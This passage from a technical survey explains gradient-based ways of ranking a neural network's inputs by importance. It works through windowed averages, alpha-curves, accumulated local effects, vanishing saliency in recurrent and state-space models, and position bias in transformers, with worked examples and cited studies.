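The researchers also ranked the inputs by how much accuracy fell when each one was disturbed. The same three inputs came first, but the two rankings differed further down, and their rank correlation over all 17 inputs is only 0.43. The four temperature inputs ranked between 5th and 10th by gradients but took the last four places by loss of accuracy. The model's output evidently changes with temperature, but in the test years this did little for its accuracy.

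### Stock markets

In *Deep Learning in Asset Pricing*, Chen, Pelger and Zhu (2019) trained a model that gives every stock a weight in a single portfolio, chosen so that exposure to this portfolio explains why some stocks earn higher returns than others. The weights depend on 46 characteristics of each firm and on four hidden states that summarize many macroeconomic series. They ranked the inputs by the average absolute derivative of the portfolio weight with respect to each input on test data. A high rank therefore means that a characteristic strongly affects how much of a stock the portfolio holds, but the characteristic may not predict the stock's return equally well.

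Most of the macroeconomic series had very similar scores, so their order in the list carries little information. All of them affect the weights only through the four hidden states, so the model may rely on a blend of many series. It would be more useful to rank the four states themselves.

*Forecasting Equity Correlations with Hybrid Transformer Graph Neural Network* (2026) multiplies gradients by input values instead of squaring the gradients. Its model uses a transformer to condense 37 features of each stock, then predicts how strongly pairs of stocks will move together. For each trading day, the analysis averages the products of gradient and input over the stocks in a sector and rescales them to add up to 1. These scores measure contribution, so they are not comparable with a ranking by squared or absolute gradients. The analysis differentiates the average of all the predicted correlations,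 so opposite effects cancel, as they do when a single backward pass starts from several forecasts. A feature that raises the correlations among banks and lowers those among utilities by the same amount would score close to zero.

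## Windowed averages for importance that varies across an input's range

A root-mean-square sensitivity covers the whole dataset, so an input that matters only in a small part of its range gets a low score. Take

$$f = x_1 + 3\max(0,\; x_2 - 1.5)$$

with independent standard normal inputs. The sensitivity to $x_1$ is always 1. The sensitivity to $x_2$ is 3 when $x_2$ exceeds 1.5, which happens in 6.7 per cent of samples, and 0 otherwise. Its root mean square is therefore $\sqrt{0.067 \times 9} = 0.78$, and $x_1$ ranks first. But among the samples with $x_2$ above 1.5, $x_2$ ranks first by 3 to 1.

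A model that forecasts electricity demand might behave like this where people use electricity for cooling but not heating. An engineer who removed temperature from the model because of its low global rank would get bad forecasts on the hottest days, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

A windowed average avoids the problem by averaging the squared sensitivities over only some of the samples, such as those in one temperature interval.

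### A suggestion from manufacturing

In *Deep Multistage Multi-Task Learning for Quality Prediction of Multistage Manufacturing Systems*, Yan, Sergin and colleagues (2021) suggest windows of this kind for a model of a production line. Their motivating case is a diaper factory with 500 to 1,000 measured variables. The model keeps a hidden state for the product and updates it at every stage with that stage's sensor readings. Stages take the place of time steps, and each has its own state-transition function.

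Yan and colleagues rank the sensors for a given quality measurement by their average squared gradients. They say the important sensors may differ from one range of values to another, so it may help to divide the range into windows and average within each. They also propose averaging over defective products only, which amounts to a window on the outcome. The hydrologists who averaged an LSTM's gradients separately over days of very low and very high flow also used windows on the outcome.

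The paper's simulated production lines are all linear, so the true sensitivities are the same in every window. These simulations therefore can't show whether windows improve a ranking.

### The procedure

Fixed windows can split a sensitive region in two or bury it in a wide interval. A sliding window is a simple extension that makes this less likely:

1. Run the backward pass for every sample and square the sensitivities.
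2. Choose a variable and sort the samples by its value. In a sequential model this can be one input cell, such as the latest temperature, or a summary, such as the highest temperature of the past 24 hours.
3. Place a window at the low end of the sorted list and average each input's squared sensitivities over the samples inside it.
4. Rank the inputs by these averages, or by their roots.
5. Move the window up a little and repeat steps 3 and 4 until it reaches the high end.

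Let $x_k$ be the variable used for sorting and $N(v)$ the set of samples whose $x_k$ lies in the window around $v$. The windowed average for input $j$ is

$$A_j(v) = \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{i \in N(v)} s_j(x^i)^2 \;\approx\; \mathbb E\big[s_j(x)^2 \mid x_k = v\big].$$

*Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) treats the global mean square as an estimate of an integral over the distribution of all inputs. The windowed average estimates the same integral over the distribution of inputs with $x_k = v$. If the windows cover the dataset without overlapping, the global mean square is the average of the windowed ones, weighted by the number of samples in each. In the threshold example, this gives $0.933 \times 0 + 0.067 \times 9 = 0.60$, which is the square of 0.78.

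The gradients require the most computation, but the program computes them only once. Trying another window width or sorting variable takes no further backward passes.

The following table gives the expected results for the threshold function with 1,000 samples, sorted by $x_2$, and a window one unit wide.

| Window on $x_2$ | Samples in the window | Root-mean-square sensitivity to $x_1$ | Root-mean-square sensitivity to $x_2$ |
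|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 341 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 242 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 136 | 1 | 1.71 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 61 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 to 3 | 21 | 1 | 3 |

### How wide the window should be

$x_2$ ranks first in the window from 1 to 2, although the model's output doesn't depend on $x_2$ in the lower half of that window. It moves into first place once the centre of the window reaches about 1.2, because only a ninth of the samples need to lie above the threshold. A narrower window would put the change in ranking closer to 1.5, but it would contain fewer samples and give noisier averages.

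The function $y = x_1x_2$, again with independent standard normal inputs, shows both errors when 1,000 samples are sorted by $x_2$ and the window is centred on 0. The squared sensitivity to $x_2$ is $x_1^2$, which has a mean of 1 but varies widely between samples. With a window 0.2 wide, which contains about 80 samples, the average has a standard error of 0.16. A window one unit wide contains about 380 samples and reduces the standard error to 0.07. But the squared sensitivity to $x_1$ is $x_2^2$, which is 0 at the centre, and the wider window raises its average from 0.003 to about 0.08.

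For smooth curves, the error from blurring grows with the square of the window's width, while the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of samples in the window. The width that balances the two shrinks with the fifth root of the dataset size, so it takes 32 times as much data to justify halving the window.

Fixing the number of samples in the window instead of its width keeps the noise more even, but makes the window very wide at the ends of the range, where samples are sparse. In the threshold example with 1,000 samples and a window of 100, the window containing the highest values includes 33 samples below 1.5. It gives $x_2$ a score of 2.45, so no window position produces the true value of 3.

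In a time series, a windowed average can also be less precise than its number of samples suggests. Sixty hourly forecasts at very high temperatures may all come from two or three heat waves and have nearly identical inputs. Resampling whole weeks rather than single hours gives a better estimate of how much the average could vary by chance.

### Which variable to sort by

In the threshold function, the effect of $x_2$ depends on its own value. A model can also have a switch, where one variable determines whether another has any effect. For example, $y = x_1 + 3x_2$ when a third input $x_3$ exceeds 1.5, and $y = x_1$ otherwise. The sensitivity to $x_2$ is again 3 in 6.7 per cent of the samples and 0 in the rest, but those samples are now spread evenly over the range of $x_2$. Sorting by $x_2$ therefore gives a score of about 0.78 in every window. The change from 0 to 3 appears only when the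 samples are sorted by $x_3$.

Without a guess about which variable acts as the switch, one has to try them all. The demand example has 72 input cells, and sorting by each gives $72 \times 72 = 5{,}184$ curves. Some of those will have high peaks by chance. A simple safeguard is to look for peaks in one half of the data and check them in the other half.

It also helps to keep the average signed sensitivity for each window, because the squares hide the direction of the effect.

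### Values and dates

A window can also select samples by date instead of by the input's value. *Sensitivity Analysis of Neural Networks*, the manual for the NeuralSens software by Portela González, Muñoz San Roque and Pizarroso Gonzalo, describes a plot for each approach. One shows the sensitivities of all samples, coloured by the value of the input, and the other plots them against time, with optional smoothing. The manual's example data are 1,980 records of electricity demand, with the date, the temperature and an index of how much work people do that day.

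The two kinds of window can give different rankings. A window on July includes cool nights as well as hot afternoons, while a window on temperatures above 30 degrees collects hot hours from any month and year. The temperature window is better for finding which inputs matter in hot weather.

Changes over calendar time are also easy to misread. A trained model that doesn't take the date as an input is the same function in January and in July. If its sensitivity to temperature changes over the year, the inputs must have moved to a region where the function has a different slope. The real relationship between temperature and demand may not have changed. Averaging over a window of dates is more informative when the operator retrains the model every month, because the function itself can then change, or when the question is about a particular period, such as one cold spell.

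Both kinds of window select whole samples. *LiteInception* (2026) instead slides a window along one sequence, hiding a few time steps at a time, and measures how far the probability of a class falls.

### Alpha-curves

Before choosing a variable to sort by, one can check whether an input has a small sensitive region. Pizarroso and colleagues do this with the input's alpha-curve, a plot of the alpha-mean of its sensitivities against $\alpha$. In the threshold example, the curve for $x_2$ is $3 \times 0.067^{1/\alpha}$, which rises from 0.20 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.78 at $\alpha = 2$ and approaches 3 as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. The curve for $x_1$ is flat at 1, and $x_2$ overtakes it at an $\alpha$ of about 2.5. A steep rise like this is a reason not to remove an input because of a low root mean square.

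The alpha-curve depends only on the sizes of the sensitivities, not on the input values where they occur, so it doesn't show where the sensitive region lies. The threshold function and the switch have identical alpha-curves for $x_2$. Pizarroso and colleagues acknowledge that a rising curve can come from either a nonlinear effect of one input or an interaction between several, and that a few extreme derivatives can inflate the values at high $\alpha$. Windowed averages can usually distinguish a nonlinear effect from an interaction, at least when the inputs are independent.

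A flat curve can mislead as well. Pizarroso and colleagues read it as a sign of a linear relationship, which is correct for a smooth function if the samples cover the whole range. But suppose demand falls by 2 megawatts per degree in every winter sample and rises by 2 in every summer sample, with no samples in between. The alpha-curve is flat at 2, although the relationship is V-shaped. The signed average reveals the problem because the negative and positive slopes cancel, at least partly.

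### The cube-root experiment

Pizarroso and colleagues demonstrate alpha-curves on the test function with the terms $X_1^2 + 2X_2$, whose full form is

$$Y = X_1^2 + 2X_2 + \tfrac{1}{10}\sqrt[3]{X_3},$$

with 50,000 samples and several further inputs that have no effect. They computed the derivatives directly from the formula, so errors in training a network play no role. By root-mean-square sensitivity, $X_3$ came far below $X_1$ and $X_2$. It also scored low with SHAP, which estimates each input's contribution, and with permutation, which shuffles an input's values and measures the loss of accuracy. The alpha-curve for $X_3$, however, rose steeply beyond $\alpha = 4$ and ended far above the curve for $X_2$. Pizarroso and colleagues conclude that $X_3$ has a local importance near zero that the other methods missed.

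The peak is real, but its height depends partly on the sample. The sensitivity to $X_3$ is $|X_3|^{-2/3}/30$, which grows without limit as $X_3$ approaches zero. Its expected square is infinite because the integral of $x^{-4/3}$ diverges at zero, and every alpha-mean with $\alpha \geq 1.5$ is also infinite. A finite sample gives a finite estimate, but the estimate tends to grow with the sample size because larger samples tend to include values closer to zero. The typical values below are approximate medians calculated from the formula.

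| Number of samples | Typical root-mean-square sensitivity to $X_3$ | Typical largest sensitivity to $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 50,000 | 0.4 | 50 |
| 1 million | 0.6 | 370 |
| 1 billion | 2.0 | 37,000 |

The root mean squares for $X_1$ and $X_2$ stay at about 2 throughout. With a billion samples, the value for $X_3$ would typically reach about the same level, although the function hasn't changed. The theory behind alpha-curves assumes a function with continuous second derivatives, and the cube root doesn't have these at zero. A trained network with smooth units has them, so its mean square is finite for standard normal inputs. The height of its peak would depend on how closely the network fitted the steep part of the curve.

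It is also debatable whether the other methods missed anything important. The cube-root term accounts for only 0.13 per cent of the variance of $Y$, so the low scores it received from SHAP and permutation are correct as measures of contribution and accuracy. Pizarroso and colleagues write that changes in $X_3$ near zero will cause large changes in $Y$, but these are large only relative to the change in $X_3$. Moving $X_3$ from −0.1 to 0.1 raises the output by 0.09, while the same move in $X_2$ raises it by 0.4. For steps centred on zero, $X_3$ has the larger effect only if the step is shorter than about 0.022, which would matter mainly to someone worried about tiny measurement errors.

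A sliding window would reveal the peak only if it were very narrow. The mean square is infinite in any window that includes zero, so averaging absolute values works better here. Between −0.1 and 0.1, the average absolute sensitivity to $X_3$ is 0.46, well below the 2 for $X_2$. It exceeds 2 only when the window extends at most about 0.011 on either side of zero, where it contains about 450 of the 50,000 samples.

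### Two real datasets

The same paper applies alpha-curves to house prices in California, using a network with one hidden layer of five units. Longitude had the highest root-mean-square sensitivity and latitude the second highest, but latitude had the largest maximum. Pizarroso and colleagues suggest that a small change in latitude might mean crossing from the first row of houses on a beach to the second. The alpha-curve can't support this explanation over any other, since it contains no information about location. A network this small is probably also too coarse to distinguish between rows of houses. Averaging the squared sensitivities to latitude within small grid cells on a map would at least show where the model is most sensitive to latitude.

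Their other dataset contains voice recordings from 42 people with early Parkinson's disease, and the network predicts the severity of their symptoms. The patient's sex had the highest root-mean-square sensitivity, but by $\alpha = 4$ two measures of irregular pitch had overtaken it. Pizarroso and colleagues tentatively link this change to subtypes of the disease. With so few patients, however, recordings from one or two unusual people could produce the same rise. Each patient's recordings form a natural window, and if only a couple of patients had high averages, the subtype explanation would look weak.

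### Accumulated local effects and partial dependence

Yan and colleagues name work by Apley from 2016 as the motivation for their gradient method. Apley and Zhu's accumulated local effects plots also average an input's derivatives within intervals of its range, but they keep the signs and then add up the averages from left to right:

$$\text{ALE}_j(v) = \int_{v_0}^{v} \mathbb E\big[s_j(x) \mid x_j = z\big]\,dz - \text{constant}.$$

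The starting point $v_0$ is the low end of the range, and the constant makes the average effect zero. The resulting curve shows, in units of the output, how the prediction changes on average as the input rises. In practice, the program runs the model twice for each sample in an interval, once with the input moved to the upper edge and once with it moved to the lower edge, and takes the difference. This doesn't require derivatives, and it also works for on-off inputs such as the holiday indicator.

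Partial dependence plots, which are older and simpler, set the input to $v$ in every sample, leave the other inputs as they are, and average the predictions. For the threshold function, both plots are flat up to 1.5 and then rise with a slope of 3.

The methods differ when inputs are correlated or interact. Take $y = x_1x_2$ again, but with a correlation of 0.8 between the two standard normal inputs:

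| Method | Result for $x_2 = v$ |
|---|---|
| Partial dependence | $0$ |
| Accumulated local effects | $0.4v^2 - 0.4$ |
| Windowed average of squared sensitivities | $0.64v^2 + 0.36$ |

Partial dependence is flat because it pairs each value of $x_2$ with every value of $x_1$, so the positive and negative products cancel. Some of these pairs, such as 2 and −2, almost never occur in the data. The accumulated effects use only the values of $x_1$ that usually occur with each value of $x_2$, so high values of both inputs are paired and raise the output.

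The windowed average splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[s_j^2 \mid x_j = v\big] = \big(\mathbb E[s_j \mid x_j = v]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\big(s_j \mid x_j = v\big).$$

The first part is the squared slope of the accumulated local effects curve. The curve leaves out the second part, which is the variation in the sensitivity due to the other inputs. At $v = 0$ in the example, the curve's slope is zero, so the windowed average of 0.36 comes entirely from the interaction. If the inputs were independent, both plots for $x_2$ would be flat everywhere, but the windowed average would be 1.

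A curve in output units makes it harder to overrate a steep but tiny effect. For the cube-root function, the accumulated effects of $X_3$ rise by only 0.25 between −2 and 2, while those of $X_2$ rise by 8. The curve for $X_3$ also shows the steep part at zero.

Gradients take much less computation. In the demand example, with 72 input cells, 1,000 samples and 20 values per cell, partial dependence takes 1.44 million runs of the model. Accumulated local effects take 144,000, two for each sample and cell. The windowed averages take 1,000 forward and backward passes, no matter how many windows one tries.

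## Importance across time steps and the fading of early inputs

A windowed average uses only selected samples but still gives each input cell its own score. In the demand example, these scores form a grid of three variables by 24 hours. Combining the scores across hours ranks the variables, and combining them across variables ranks the lags, where a lag is the number of steps between an input and the output.

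### Scores for variables and lags

Let $r_{k,j}$ be the root-mean-square sensitivity of the output to variable $j$ at lag $k$. For recurrent networks with one output per sequence, Horel and colleagues propose the following scores for a variable and for a lag:

$$\lambda_j = \frac{100}{C}\, r_{0,j}, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{100}{Kp} \sum_{j=1}^{p} r_{k,j}.$$

The constants $C$ and $K$ make each set of scores add up to 100. A plot of $\gamma_k$ against $k$ is a lag profile for all the variables together, and a plot of $r_{k,j}$ is the lag profile of one variable.

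As written, the variable score uses only lag 0, so a variable that acts after a delay can score zero. For example, if $y_t = u_t + 5v_{t-3}$, the variable score gives 100 per cent to $u$ and nothing to $v$, while the lag score gives 83 per cent to lag 3, where only $v$ has an effect. The formula for networks with an output at every step also misses delayed effects, because it averages each output's sensitivity to the input at the same step.

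Summing the squares over all lags closes the gap:

$$R_j = \sqrt{\sum_{k} r_{k,j}^2}.$$

In the example, $R$ is 1 for $u$ and 5 for $v$. If each reading of variable $j$ has a small independent error with standard deviation $d$, the root-mean-square change in the output is about $R_j d$.

### Adding before or after squaring

Consider a model that responds only to the change in a variable:

$$y_t = u_t - u_{t-1}.$$

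A model that subtracts the previous temperature reading from the current one has sensitivities of 1 at lag 0 and −1 at lag 1. Their signed sum is 0, so a thermometer that reads two degrees too high all day leaves the output unchanged. Their squares sum to 2, so if the two readings have independent errors of equal variance, the output's error has twice that variance.

Errors in real measurements usually lie between these cases. If errors $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $\rho_k$, and $s_k$ is the sensitivity at lag $k$, the variance of the output's error is

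$$d^2 \sum_k \sum_l s_k s_l\, \rho_{|k-l|}.$$

With no correlation between steps, this is $d^2$ times the sum of squares, and with perfect correlation, it is $d^2$ times the square of the signed sum. For the difference model with a correlation of 0.95, it is $0.1d^2$, much closer to the signed result.

Squaring first can also underrate a variable. Suppose the output is the average of the last 24 values of $u$ plus half the latest value of $v$. The sensitivity to each value of $u$ is 1/24, so $R$ is 0.20 for $u$ and 0.5 for $v$. But raising every value of $u$ by one unit changes the output by 1, while doing the same to $v$ changes it by 0.5. Recording $u$ every ten minutes instead of every hour would lower its $R$ further, because the same effect would be spread over 144 readings.

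To rank variables by the effect of a constant shift over a whole dataset, one has to add the signed sensitivities within each sample and only then square and average:

$$\sqrt{\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \Big(\sum_k s_{k,j}(x^i)\Big)^2}.$$

### Reading a lag profile

Recent inputs often rank highest, and sometimes that ranking is justified. In *Multilevel Wavelet Decomposition Network for Interpretable Time Series Analysis*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) averaged the absolute derivative at each time step over a dataset. The latest steps scored highest in a model that forecast the number of users at mobile-phone base stations in Wuxi. In a classifier of heart recordings, the highest scores were at about steps 100 to 110, which contain the T-wave, the part of the heartbeat in which the heart relaxes.

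The difference makes sense for the two tasks, since the current number of users is a good guide to the next few minutes, whereas the informative part of a heartbeat can come anywhere. But the forecaster also passes its inputs through LSTMs, while the heart classifier uses feedforward networks, so some of the importance of recent steps in the forecaster could come from the LSTMs themselves.

### Why early inputs fade

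In a recurrent network, the sensitivity to an input $k$ steps back contains a product of $k$ Jacobians. If each Jacobian shrinks every vector to at most a fraction $q$ of its length, the product shrinks it to at most $q^k$ of its length. With $q = 0.9$, at most about 12 per cent of the length remains after 20 steps, 0.5 per cent after 50 and 0.003 per cent after 100. This shrinking of sensitivity to early inputs is called vanishing saliency.

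LSTMs were meant to ease the problem, and how far they do depends on the forget gate. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, differentiate the LSTM's output $h_t$ with respect to $h_{t-1}$. They drop the terms that contain recurrent weights, which vanish over many steps if the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is below 1. This leaves

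$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot \big(1 - \tanh^2(c_t)\big) \odot f_t,$$

where $o_t$ is the output gate, $c_t$ the internal state and $f_t$ the forget gate.

Multiplying this expression over many steps overstates the fading. The internal state passes directly from one step to the next without going through the output gate or the hyperbolic tangent. Those two factors therefore apply only once, at the end:

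$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial c_t} \approx o_T \odot \big(1 - \tanh^2(c_T)\big) \odot f_T \odot f_{T-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{t+1}.$$

Suppose the output gate is 0.5, the slope of the hyperbolic tangent is 0.8 and the forget gate is 0.99. Over 50 steps, the repeated version gives about $10^{-20}$ and the direct route gives 0.24. Ismail and colleagues are still right that the forget gate controls the fading. A forget gate of 0.9 leaves 0.5 per cent of the derivative after 50 steps. A forget gate of 0.5, the approximate value for an untrained gate whose total input is close to zero, leaves a fraction of about $10^{-21}$ after 70 steps.

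The same product also affects training. If the derivatives from an early input are tiny, training gets almost no signal that the input is useful, and the finished network may not use it.

Preventing the derivatives from vanishing doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to use early inputs. Zucchet and Orvieto analyse a single linear unit, $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t$. For uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, the mean squared derivative of the state with respect to the weight $\lambda$ is

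$$\frac{1+\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the half-life of an input's effect from about 7 steps to 69, and raises this mean square from 264 to about 251,000. A small adjustment to $\lambda$ during training then changes the state greatly, which makes long memories hard to learn even in a stable network. Correlated inputs make the problem worse. According to Zucchet and Orvieto, LSTMs and state-space models reduce the problem by rescaling their inputs and by expressing $\lambda$ through another parameter that allows finer adjustments near 1.

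### The box experiments

Ismail and colleagues tested whether gradients identify important inputs that occur at different times. Each artificial sample had 100 variables and 100 time steps of random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. They added 1 to the cells inside a box for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The box covered either the first 30 steps, steps 30 to 70, or the last 30. Everything outside it was noise, so a model could tell the classes apart only by using the box.

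They then compared the absolute gradients with the sample, using a weighted overlap score. To compute it, they took the smaller of the absolute input and the absolute gradient in each cell, summed these values over all cells, and divided by the sum of the larger values. The table also includes a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sequence in both directions, and variants with additions described below.

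| Model | Early box: overlap (accuracy) | Middle box: overlap (accuracy) | Late box: overlap (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 (53.4%) | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.000 (50.7%) | 0.000 (53.2%) | 0.013 (100%) |
| LSTM with max pooling | 0.002 (99.9%) | 0.001 (100%) | 0.002 (100%) |
| LSTM with self-attention | 0.048 (100%) | 0.048 (100%) | 0.045 (100%) |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) |

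The LSTM's overlap of zero for the early box may be correct. The network's accuracy was 53.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so it had hardly learned to use the box and should not be sensitive to it. The failure was in the training, and an accurate explanation of this network would leave the box blank.

That explanation does not hold for the middle box. The network reached 98.6 per cent accuracy, so it must have used the box, yet the overlap was still zero. Anyone using the gradients to identify the inputs the network relied on would have missed the only informative ones.

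The gradients may nevertheless have been correct as derivatives. A recurrent unit can remember an input without remaining sensitive to it. Take

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t),$$

which starts at 0. A single positive input pushes the state towards 0.96 and a negative one towards −0.96, and with no further input it stays there forever. So the unit remembers the sign of the input perfectly. But each step at 0.96 multiplies the derivative by 0.17, and after ten steps about $10^{-8}$ is left. A slightly larger or smaller input would have led to the same state, so the derivative is rightly close to zero, although flipping the input's sign would have changed the answer. An LSTM that settles on a class during the middle box and then stores its decision could behave in the same way.

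Fading alone doesn't explain the low scores. Max pooling passes each unit's highest value over the whole sequence to the output, so early steps have a short route to it. The model with max pooling was almost perfectly accurate wherever the box was, but its overlap was close to zero even for the late box. One possible reason is that a very confident classifier has small gradients everywhere. The score depends on the size of the gradients, so it is lower for such a classifier even if its ranking of the cells is right.

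The score also has an unusual scale. It compares the gradients with the input, including its noise, so only a map that copies the absolute value of every input cell can reach 1. A map with 1 in every cell of the box and 0 elsewhere would score about 0.23 if the box covered all 100 variables for 30 steps, and less if the box were smaller, so scores of 0.103 to 0.124 are better than they look.

### Input-cell attention

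The most successful variant in the table replaces the LSTM's current input with a weighted average of all the inputs so far. At each step $t$, a small network computes several sets of weights over steps 1 to $t$, each summing to 1. The model uses each set to compute a weighted sum of the input vectors, averages these sums, and passes the result to the LSTM. At the last step, every input therefore has a direct route to the output that avoids the long product of Jacobians.

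Input-cell attention has to operate throughout the sequence. When Ismail and colleagues applied it only to the last ten steps, the gradients reached further back than in an ordinary LSTM but still vanished. Combining it with self-attention, which takes a weighted average of the hidden states, gave an overlap of 0.124 for the early box but only 0.014 for the middle and late ones, with nearly perfect accuracy throughout. A model with a better saliency map can still be less accurate. When the box's position varied from sample to sample, input-cell attention had a higher overlap than self-attention (0.104 against 0.060) but a lower accuracy (77.6 per cent against 100).

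Input-cell attention also can't explain an LSTM that someone has already trained. It creates a different model, which may use different inputs.

The same paper describes a test on brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, in which the model had to identify the task a person was performing. Each sequence had scans made during the task, followed by scans from a rest period. Models trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so the end of the sequence held no useful information. Even so, more than 70 per cent of the top-ranked tenth of the LSTM's inputs came from the rest period.

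Removing the inputs that the LSTM's own gradients ranked highest lowered its accuracy by 2 per cent. Removing those that the attention model's gradients ranked highest lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 6 per cent, so the LSTM relied more on the second set. This is better evidence than the overlap scores that the LSTM's ranking was misleading, because the drop in accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gradients.

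A later remedy, proposed in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021), changes the training instead of the architecture. It repeatedly substitutes random values for the inputs that have the smallest gradients and penalises the model if its output changes. In a repeat of the box test, an ordinary LSTM again did better the later the box came, while an LSTM trained in this way found the box at any position. The procedure is slower, taking about 75 seconds instead of 24 per pass through the data for one image classifier. Over ten artificial datasets, the LSTM's gradient rankings still had lower precision than a random ranking with either kind of training.

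### State-space models

The influence of early inputs also fades in newer recurrent models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on this influence for layers whose transition matrix $A_t$ is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, as in Mamba. If $a$ is the largest entry across all steps, the sensitivity of the output at step $t$ to the input at step $s$ is at most proportional to $a^{t-s}$. Making the matrix depend on the input, as Mamba does, doesn't remove this limit.

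The limit alone is a poor guide to how fast a given model loses sensitivity to early inputs. With $a = 0.999$, it still allows 37 per cent of the original sensitivity after 1,000 steps. So Wang and colleagues also measured the derivatives in Mamba models of several sizes. The logarithm of the sensitivity fell roughly linearly with distance, before and throughout training, so the decay can't come only from what the models learned from their data.

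The researchers also checked whether early inputs really matter less to these models. The models classified small photographs, each given as a sequence of 1,024 pixels, and the researchers added noise to the first or last 32 pixels.

| Model | Accuracy without noise | Noise in the first 32 pixels | Noise in the last 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.674 | 0.658 | 0.126 |
| RWKV | 0.474 | 0.466 | 0.150 |
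| H3 | 0.654 | 0.654 | 0.569 |
| Transformer | 0.580 | 0.447 | 0.535 |

Mamba and two related recurrent models, RWKV and H3, barely reacted to noise at the start of the input, but noise at the end made Mamba and RWKV almost useless. The low gradient sensitivity of these models to early inputs matches the effect of disturbing those inputs. This makes a steep lag profile for Mamba more trustworthy than the LSTM's blank map of the middle box, though the profile may reflect the architecture more than which pixels are informative.

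A test with long documents also suggests that early inputs fade. Mamba-Codestral-7B, a language model, retrieved a planted statement more reliably when it was near the end, while position made little difference for Mistral-7B, a transformer. To reduce the fading, Wang and colleagues fix one entry of the transition matrix at 1, so that this part of the state never decays, and another at 0, which stops the model from blending its inputs too much. This improved recall of distant items.

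### Transformers

Transformers show a different pattern. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, computed lag profiles for ten language models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. For each of 256 input tokens (words or parts of words), they took the gradient of the predicted word's probability with respect to that token and averaged the gradient's length over 1,000 texts. Many of the profiles were U-shaped, with the first and last tokens scoring higher than those in the middle.

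A small calculation shows how this can happen without any learning. Suppose each position's new vector is half its old vector plus half the average of all vectors up to and including that position. The half that stays in place represents the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. With four positions and two such layers, the influences on the last position are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
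|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the last position | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Position 1 scores well because its effect reaches the output by more routes than that of position 2 or 3. The causal mask prevents each position from using later ones, so only position 1 enters every average. Position 4 scores well because the residual connection carries its vector straight to the output.

Without residual connections, the first position would eventually dominate the output. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, the output depends only on the first token as the number of layers goes to infinity. Positional encodings can counteract this by favouring nearby tokens, and *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that the net effect of these encodings and the causal mask need not rise or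 fall steadily with distance.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found that sensitivity across input positions was U-shaped in Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer language model, before any training. Over 2,048 tokens, the highest sensitivity was about 100 times the lowest. Training deepened the U, raising the ratio to about 1,000. Chowdhury cautions that these derivatives don't directly measure how well a model retrieves information from the middle of a text.

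A high rank for the first input of a transformer is therefore weak evidence that its content matters. This can be corrected for by comparing the trained model's importance profile with that of the same architecture before training. In Chowdhury's measurements on inputs made of 300-token excerpts from different documents, the trained model's profile had sharp peaks at the joins, while the untrained model's profile was smooth. Training must have produced the peaks, though the broad U-shape could arise without it.

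These results concern language models with a causal mask. In a forecasting transformer that lets every position attend to the whole sequence, the first hour of input doesn't have this advantage.

### Attribution methods built for time series

Recent methods for time series mostly try to respect the order of the inputs, which an ordinary gradient ranking ignores. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) adapts integrated gradients. With a baseline of zero, the usual method shrinks the whole series at once, so the intermediate series keep the same shape and may be unlike anything in the training data. TIMING instead keeps randomly chosen segments at their original values while it shrinks the rest, and averages the gradients over many such choices. The scores therefore also reflect how the model responds when part of the temporal pattern breaks down. However, the contributions no longer add up to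 the change in the output.

Jang and colleagues also object to the usual test of such methods, which removes all the top-ranked cells together and measures how much the prediction changes. If one cell raises a probability by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, removing both leaves the prediction unchanged. They instead remove the cells one after another and add up the absolute changes.

On a recurrent network that predicted deaths from hospital records, TIMING scored 0.366 by this measure and ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.342. The seven methods designed for time series scored between 0.013 and 0.204. TIMING's lead over integrated gradients was about the size of the standard error, 0.021, but it was much larger on some other datasets, such as boiler data, where the two scored 1.58 and 0.75. The researchers acknowledge that a ranking that alternates between positive and negative cells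 can inflate the score.

TIMING did less well on artificial data where the important cells are known. On one such dataset its recall was 0.43, compared with 0.85 for ContraLSP, a method that learns which cells to mask. These comparisons also don't isolate the problem of early inputs, so they don't show how much TIMING helps when a recurrent network's gradients fade.

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) criticises gradient methods for scoring each cell of the input grid independently. It notes that even temporal saliency rescaling, which combines gradients in two steps, produces a flat map of cells. A doctor may care more about a three-hour fall in blood pressure than about any single reading.

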